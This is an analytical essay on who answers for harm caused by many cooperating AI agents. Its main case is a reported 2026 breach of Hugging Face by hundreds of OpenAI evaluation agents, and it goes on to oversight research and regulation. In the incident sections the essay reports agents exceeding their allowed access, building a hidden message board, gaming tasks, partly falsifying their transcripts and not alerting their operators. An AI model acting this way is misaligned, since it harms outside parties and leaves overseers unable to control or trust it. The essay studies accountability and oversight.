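Hugging Face could see what the attacker was doing but could not identify it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as one "autonomous AI agent system" and reported analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, and matched them with its own records.

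OpenAI was running the agents but didn't know that Hugging Face was their victim. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, but OpenAI says in its technical report that nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew the attacker had them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

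It took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to find the organisation behind the attack, and this was possible because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept evidence and were willing to compare it. Hugging Face never had to count the agents. It had treated some 700 of them as a single attacker, and once it learned that they were all OpenAI's, it knew whom to ask for an explanation. To that extent, the case supports the liability view.

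### What three investigators could reconstruct

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then tried to work out what individual agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. This was about 72 transcripts per investigator per day, and most were extremely long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

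The records were good enough to connect most messages to the agents that wrote them. The investigators took 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is an impressive result for one step in assigning responsibility, tracing a message to the instance that wrote it.

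Identifying the agents was harder because they had chosen their own names instead of being assigned identifiers. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The agents had partly falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small.

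The AI analysts were another source of error. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not catch any of them lying but isn't confident that it would have. A court would have good reason to hesitate before blaming a particular agent on this evidence, although nobody could have read so much material in six days without AI help.

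Even so, the investigators identified the agents behind several important steps.

| Agent | What it did | Why it may not have been decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of the main message board | Opened the board and apparently started the search for Hugging Face credentials | Other agents were already using a different board |
| The founder's successor | Sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active | It was not a main coordinator of the attack |
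| Finder of the credentials | Shared them and found the first way in | Another agent found a separate way to obtain data |
| A leading coordinator of the attack | Gained deeper access and directed other agents | Hundreds of agents were working on the same problem |

The successor looks most like a ringleader. The founder had passed its notes to this new instance, which had the same task and a much larger budget. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from the successor, directly or through other agents. But the agents didn't necessarily carry out these assignments, many of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face. By the day the attack began in earnest, the successor was sending only about 5 per cent of assignments.

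Finding out whether any of these agents was decisive would require rerunning the evaluation many times without that agent. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, even for its own researchers. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented the best test of what had caused the attack.

The investigators could usually say who had done what, but because several agents had acted together, they could not say whose action had made the difference. Nian and colleagues, who argue for better records, also describe tracing who caused an outcome when several agents are involved as a largely unsolved problem.

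The records still showed differences between agents that do not matter under the liability view. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it, and up to a few dozen did not. An engineer studying why some copies of a model refuse to join an attack would start with those few dozen, and would need more than the company's name to find them.

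### Benchmarks for finding the decisive step

Researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the task of finding which agent is responsible for a failure. Most of them use the 2025 benchmark "Who and When", which contains 184 failed runs from two agent systems using the model GPT-4o. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), each run is labeled with the decisive step, and a method has to find that step from the record of the run.

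*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two ways to score an answer. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds the exact step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent. Suppose sub-agent 07 took 100 actions in the invoice case and a method wrongly named its search for the supplier's address as the faulty step. The method would get credit for the agent but not for the step. In 2025, the benchmark's creators reported best results of 53.5 per cent for agent accuracy and 14.2 per cent for step accuracy.

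Most early methods gave the whole run to a language model and asked it to find the mistake. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) instead gives every step an error score without generating text, based partly on how the content changes from one step to the next and on where the step comes in the run. On Who and When, it was better at finding the decisive step than methods based on language models, and it took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them, which makes it practical to check many more runs. But the early methods' accuracy was so low that a new method could improve on it considerably and still pick the wrong step most of the time.

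*DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracing failures get worse on long records. It proposes first working out which steps depended on which, then following the chain that led to the failure. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens, so they would severely test any of these methods.

Another approach is to train a model specifically for the task. AgenTracer, for example, was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, since even an expert may be unsure which step was decisive. This ambiguity also makes the scores harder to interpret, because if two careful people would label a run differently, a method that disagrees with the label may not be wrong.

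The ambiguity comes partly from the definition. *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. In the invoice case, the company would have kept its $50,000 if sub-agent 07 had rejected the forged letter or if sub-agent 15 had phoned the supplier before paying. Sub-agent 07's mistake counts as the decisive error only because it came first.

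That is a reasonable convention for an engineer, who can fix the problem before it spreads, but a poor rule for assigning blame. If the company had told sub-agent 15 to phone the supplier before any payment over $10,000, an auditor might well consider the sub-agent's failure the more serious one.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several combinations of agent and step can pass such a test in one run. It also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted at once, and each could read what the others had just posted. Better scores on Who and When would therefore be weak evidence that a method could find the decisive agent in such an incident.

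These methods are also limited to the steps in the record. If an OpenAI employee made the decisive mistake, it won't be in any agent's transcript, and the method will still attribute the failure to an agent.

### Two formulas for sharing responsibility

An alternative to finding one decisive agent is to give each participant a number. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure based on how close each participant came to being decisive:

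responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

A participant's responsibility for an outcome can be measured as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that participant. Suppose a motion passes 11 to 0. If five of the other voters had opposed it, the result would have been 6 to 5, and one more change would have defeated it. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the motion had passed 6 to 5, k would be 0 for each of the six supporters, and each would have a responsibility of 1.

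These numbers add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they aren't shares of a whole, and a court couldn't divide damages by multiplying the loss by each score. In the invoice case, sub-agents 07 and 15 would both score 1, because the loss depended on each of them. Those scores seem to describe what happened correctly, but the company can't use them to decide which of the two to worry about.

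Each agent's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face depends on how many of the 700 agents the attack needed, which nobody knows. If any 100 would have been enough, 600 others would have had to stay out before one agent's participation mattered, so each agent's responsibility would be 1/601, or less than 0.2 per cent. If the attack had needed all 700, each agent's responsibility would be 1.

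OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation scores 1 on the same measure, because the attack would not have happened without it. This fits the liability view's prediction that responsibility becomes clearer at the level of the organisation. But other necessary conditions would also score 1, including some that were nobody's fault, so the score cannot replace a judgement about who behaved badly.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) bases accountability on how much authority each party passed on. A delegation degree of 0 means an agent may only make recommendations, and a degree of 1 means it acts without review. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept. The last agent in the chain keeps all the authority it received.

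Suppose the clerk delegates to the orchestrator with a degree of 0.9, the orchestrator to a sub-agent with 0.8, and the sub-agent to a verification agent with 0.5. The last column shows the weights applied to the $50,000 loss.

| Party | Calculation | Weight | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 | $5,000 |
| Orchestrator | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 | $9,000 |
| Sub-agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 | $18,000 |
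| Verification agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 | $18,000 |

Sun's definition omits the first row and gives weights only to the agents that receive authority. These weights add up to 0.9, although the paper claims to prove that they always add up to 1. The terms in the proof cancel to leave the first delegation degree, so the claim holds only if that degree is 1. An appendix identifies the problem for a chain with one agent and defines that agent's weight as 1, but it repeats the faulty algebra for longer chains.

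The shares of responsibility add up correctly once the share the originator kept is counted. Leaving that share out matters more than its size suggests, because the originator may be the only human in the chain.

Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, meant to show how far responsibility can concentrate. In this example the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³, or 0.999, while the largest actual weight is 0.36. An investigator can learn almost nothing from the limit because it is so close to 1.

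A more basic objection is that the weights ignore what anyone did. Suppose the verification agent warned that the letter was forged and the sub-agent changed the bank details anyway. The verification agent would still have a weight of 0.36, because the degrees of delegation were the same. And if the clerk had delegated everything, with a degree of 1, the clerk's weight would be zero. A company could therefore eliminate its share by letting its agents act without review, even though liability is supposed to encourage companies to review what their agents do.

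Sun suggests the weights could support liability rules, but the paper contains only a plan for experiments. The formula also describes a single chain, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a message board where an agent might take ideas from 50 others and instructions from three.

Chockler and Halpern's measure is the more useful of the two for an investigation because it at least depends on what would have happened otherwise, but neither measure is ready to be used to decide how much each party should pay.

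### Which agents to stop, what to repair and who should pay

Much of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a single question. During an incident, a company has to decide which agents to stop, and the right answer may be a particular instance. Afterwards it has to decide what to repair, which may be a model or a procedure. Someone also has to decide who pays, and that may be a company.

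Stopping one instance makes sense when its harm is separate from the others' work, as with sub-agent 07, but much less sense when agents share discoveries and can take over each other's work, as the founder's successor did.

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the whole evaluation rather than trying to identify which instances were responsible. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of internal research models was shut down, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Stopping them all was surely right when the attack was so recent and so poorly understood, but it also ended the work of many agents that had never used the message board. Better records might have let OpenAI stop fewer of these agents.

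One event during the attack gives a little evidence about the effect of stopping the leaders. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. By then or soon after, all 11 agents that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but some agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. We can't tell how much losing the coordinators mattered, because many other agents stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their tasks.

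The case for looking beyond individual agents is strongest for repairs. OpenAI had tried a narrower repair just before the attack. After agents caused an outage in early July, it took the affected software offline, replaced it with a fresh copy without their messages, and stopped giving new agents the login that the earlier ones had all shared. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate.

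OpenAI notes that the research model was trained when agents could already use an unintended message board. If the model had learned to look for one, removing a particular board or agent would not have helped for long. The tasks also encouraged cheating. The evaluation's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents looked for another way to pass.

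Some of the faults were human. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert was one of several warning signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

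OpenAI could not rely on the agents to alert it either. Only a handful of the 1,200 considered doing so, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

Whichever of the 700 agents did the most, OpenAI would still need to isolate its agents properly, remove impossible tasks, change how it trains its models and make sure that warnings reach people who can stop a run. The outside investigators were not asked to judge most of this, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or its response. As a result, the most detailed independent account of the incident is about the agents, which are the participants least able to answer for it.

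Dividing the loss among the agents would be pointless, since all of them were OpenAI's and none could pay. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A lack of malice might matter to the police, but it would not defeat a negligence claim. The alert of 27 June would probably be better evidence of carelessness than anything in the agents' transcripts.

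The parties could still argue about whether other organisations and people share responsibility. The agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and used credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Under joint and several liability, Hugging Face could leave that argument to OpenAI. OpenAI would then need records of how each weakness contributed, but it still wouldn't need to rank its agents.

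The incident was an easy case for the liability view in one respect, because a single company owned every agent. If the 700 agents had belonged to 70 companies and met on a public message board, Hugging Face would have had to identify at least one owner and show that that owner's agents took part. An owner whose agents had only read the board would want to prove that, and an owner that paid the full loss would want to recover most of it from the other 69. All of them would need to know which agents did what.

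## Can one person answer for many agents?

A company can name an owner for every agent before work starts, even if no one could later show which agent changed the outcome. Supporters of this rule fear that if everyone shares a duty, no one will take responsibility for it. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. If the clerk's company had named an owner for each sub-agent, the supplier would at least have had someone to ask.

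Opponents reply that naming a responsible person achieves little unless that person has time to notice a mistake, enough knowledge to recognise it and the power to stop it. Without these, the rule only supplies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the classic version of this objection in a 2019 article on what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and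 didn't understand the emergency, but they received much of the blame.

The clerk is in a similar position. The company owes the supplier its $50,000 in any case, so the dispute is about which individual must explain the loss and perhaps lose a job over it. A manager could truthfully say that the clerk was in charge of all 20 sub-agents, and the company could easily leave it there without asking who decided that one clerk could supervise 20.

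### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose the company tells the clerk to review all 2,000 actions. At 30 seconds each, this takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. If each sub-agent acts every 30 seconds, the sub-agents finish the batch in 50 minutes, so a clerk who reviewed actions as they happened could keep up with only one sub-agent.

A random 5 per cent sample, or 100 actions, would take 50 minutes to review. But it has only a 5 per cent chance of including the change of bank details, or any other single bad action. The clerk also has to recognise the problem:

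chance of catching an error = chance of selecting it × chance of recognising it

Suppose the clerk has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the forgery from a quick look, and a 95 per cent chance after phoning the supplier. Suppose also that 12 of the 2,000 actions change a supplier's bank details.

| What the clerk reviews | Time | Chance of selecting the forged change | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
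| All 2,000 actions | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100% | 50% |
| A random 100 actions | 50 minutes | 5% | 2.5% |
| The 12 changes of bank details | 6 minutes | 100% | 50% |
| The same 12, with a ten-minute phone call each | 2 hours | 100% | 95% |

The first row is generous, since nobody stays alert for 16 hours.

A targeting rule for 100 reviews does better than chance only if it selects the harmful action more than one time in 20. Even a sensible-looking rule can fail to do this. If the clerk checked the 100 largest payments, they would miss the change of bank details, because it moved no money. A company also can't write a rule for a kind of mistake it hasn't thought of, so some of the reviews should stay random. Random checks work much better against errors that copies share than against a single error. If all 20 sub-agents each make the same mistake once, a random sample of 100 actions has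 a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of those mistakes.

### Fan-out, an estimate from robotics

Robotics researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, took up a similar question in the early 2000s. They wanted to know how many machines one operator could run, a number they called fan-out. Their estimate uses the time an operator can leave a machine alone, N, and the time each intervention takes, I:

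fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and each intervention takes two, the operator can attend to five other robots before the first needs help again. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or 6, including the first robot.

This assumes that the operator always notices at once when a robot needs help and is free to give it. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones by one person, added the time that machines spend waiting. A drone may have to queue while the operator deals with another, or wait because the operator has lost track of it. If W is the total wait for each intervention, the estimate becomes:

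fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1

If we add one minute in the queue and two minutes before the operator notices, the fan-out in the example falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1, or 3. In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell published in 2008, adding waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of loss of awareness.

Even the corrected formula may fit software agents badly. It assumes that a neglected machine visibly gets worse until someone helps it. Sub-agent 07 accepted the forgery and carried on at full speed, so an observer would have concluded that the clerk could leave it alone indefinitely. Interventions also vary in length, because the longer an agent has been working, the more the supervisor has to read before stepping in.

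Requests for help may also arrive together. If all 20 sub-agents reach an unclear instruction at once and each needs two minutes of the clerk's time, the last one waits 38 minutes, unless software can combine their questions. More importantly, fan-out estimates how many machines one person can keep working, but whether that person can fairly answer for the machines depends on how many of their errors he or she would catch.

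### What people do when they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it was running. One developer tried to correct an agent midway, but it didn't get back on track, and the developer had to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

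Most of the remaining supervision was review after the agent had finished, and the developers took four shortcuts in it. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, which is weak reassurance if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

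An accounts clerk could easily take the same shortcuts. The orchestrator's plan to clear 400 invoices would have looked sensible, and the $50,000 payment would have passed a check against the invoice and the account on file.

Developers found that code they hadn't written took longer to understand, and whenever an agent corrected something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. For these reasons, Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard the shortcuts as laziness.

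The study has limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most participants had generous budgets for AI. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The interviews didn't measure how many errors people missed, or whether they missed more as they ran more agents. They are good evidence that experienced people don't check everything, but they can't show how much this matters.

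Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code cover far more people and are somewhat more encouraging. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work it does after one message), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people ceasing to approve every step and learning to intervene when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but people also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and the data don't show what share of errors users caught.

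Anthropic has also said that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. The rate could be that high because the agent is reliable and users check its requests carefully, or because users approve them without reading.

### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents take more actions, and take them faster, than their supervisors can properly examine. Supervisors start to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task, which psychologists call automation bias. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, which is often called approval fatigue. Over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for months before anything goes wrong, while the company's records would list a named person as approving every action.

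Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce confident, simplified plans that discourage careful reading.

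Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new measurements and relies heavily on self-reports and research into other kinds of automation. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The feedback loop is also still a hypothesis.

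### Ways to extend one person's reach

Asking for approval only when an action is consequential would cut the clerk's decisions from 2,000 to 12. Mitchell and colleagues would also slow these decisions down, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. It is difficult to decide which actions to send to a person. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention and suggests that an agent may itself have to judge when to ask for help. Relying on the agent's judgment would have failed in the invoice case, because sub-agent 07 had classified the letter as genuine. A rule that requires approval for every change of bank details applies even when the agent has no doubts.

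A cap on agents per person is simple to state, and it would force a company to add supervisors as it adds agents. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much supervision they need. Five agents that change bank details may need more attention than 50 that look up addresses, and a company could evade the cap by having one agent do the work of 20.

Reid and colleagues would instead limit how many reviews one person does in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Above the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If agents changed bank details 30 times an hour and each check took ten minutes, the company would need five reviewers. This is a better limit, although a company will be tempted to set it too high, because it slows the agents down just when they are getting the most done.

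One way to find the right limit is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues would compare that count with what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 46 to 88 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or a change of task. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate their staff.

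An orchestrator could also summarise the sub-agents' work, so the clerk might see a short list of exceptions instead of 2,000 actions. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a system that turns a request into goals, attaches conditions that software can check and shows the user progress on each goal, with the details hidden unless the user opens them. When two goals conflict, such as a flight and an evening show, the system pauses only the affected work and suggests repairs.

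The forgery probably wouldn't be on that list. The $50,000 payment matched the company's files, so the display would show it as a success. Such a summary only helps with problems that somebody thought to write a condition for. Zhou left user tests for future work, so it isn't known whether the display helps people catch errors.

An AI supervisor could read all 2,000 actions as they happened, but it may share the blind spots of the agents it checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models recognised their own outputs and scored them more favourably than those of other models. The paper suggests running the supervisor on a different model from the agents. It would also let the supervisor restrict an agent, refer an action to a person or require another approval, but never give an agent more authority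 than the written rules allow. This limits the damage a faulty supervisor can do, but it doesn't help when the supervisor overlooks a forged letter. A person still has to answer for choosing and testing the supervisor.

Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance by role, for example to system owners and people with authority to approve actions, so that nobody has to identify a single decisive actor afterwards. In the invoice case, an engineer would answer for how the agents were set up, the head of accounts for letting the agents change bank details and for providing enough reviewers, and the clerk for the instruction. Each would answer for a decision they had time to think about, which seems the best protection against a moral crumple zone.

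When responsibility is split between two roles, neither person may answer for a mistake. The head of accounts might say that the engineer should have kept outside letters away from the agents, and the engineer might say that nobody asked for this. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the approval or have to meet targets that reward speed, which rules out a clerk whose job is to clear invoices.

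### Judgement written in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose the most ambitious remedy. The responsible person would decide in advance what agents may do and put these decisions into legal instruments that software can apply. Before an agent acted, the software would check the action against the instrument's clauses, then allow it, deny it or escalate it to the responsible person. Blycha and colleagues compare this to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to treat a later trade within those settings as the act of the person who chose them, even though that person isn't involved when it happens.

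In the invoice case, the head of accounts could write a clause requiring a phone call to the supplier before any change to its bank details. The same clause would apply to 20 sub-agents or 2,000, so one person could govern far more actions than they could review.

The proposal is convincing for risks that someone has foreseen. Blycha and colleagues accept that clauses will leave things out. An agent could stay within a spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them about prices. They would add an AI check for vaguer standards such as honesty and send unclear cases to a person, who would again have some cases to review. If too many cases arrived, the system would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver.

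The design would also record each approval under the approver's name, so that an approval given by reflex could be traced. A court would then know whom to question, but the record wouldn't make approvers more attentive. If the company gave them more cases than they could read, the record would mainly help the company blame them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't guarantee the quality of a person's judgement. They plan a simulation but haven't yet measured the design's effect.

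One person can therefore reasonably answer for the rules that a thousand agents follow, if that person had the time and authority to write them well. Answering for each action the agents take is much harder, and the clerk could have done so for only one of the 20 sub-agents.

### What the EU and Singapore ask of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. A company that assigned oversight of a high-risk system to an untrained clerk with no power to stop it would breach these duties once they apply.

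The Act doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee. It sets a minimum number of people only for certain biometric identifications, which at least two people must separately confirm before anyone acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at every decision. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents won't count as high-risk, and they consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems that companies build to work largely without people.

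Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It recommends that organisations allocate responsibility among the people involved and set checkpoints where a person must approve actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones such as payments. It also recommends that they train overseers to recognise common failures, guard against automation bias and regularly audit whether the oversight works. The framework fits the invoice case better than the EU's rules do, but under both, each company decides how many agents one person can oversee.

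### Measuring the limit

To base that number on evidence, a company or regulator would need to know how the share of errors a supervisor catches changes as the number of agents rises. An experiment could randomly assign accounts clerks to supervise one, five, 20 or 100 agents, all doing the same kind of work at the same pace. The researchers would plant forged letters, duplicate invoices and mistakes that several agents share, at the same rate per agent in every group. They would record how many of these each clerk caught before any money left the company. They would also have to count the legitimate actions that clerks stopped, since a clerk who refused everything would catch every error.

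The experiment would have to run for weeks, because fatigue and loss of skill take time to appear. Each group would need at least 80 planted errors to distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent, and probably many more, because errors reviewed by the same clerk aren't independent. Repeating the experiment with summaries, AI supervisors or approval only for changes of bank details would show which remedies let a clerk handle more agents.

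If clerks caught nearly the same share of errors with 20 agents as with one, it would be fair to expect the clerk in the invoice case to answer for all 20. But if that share fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the first person to question would be whoever gave one clerk 20 agents.
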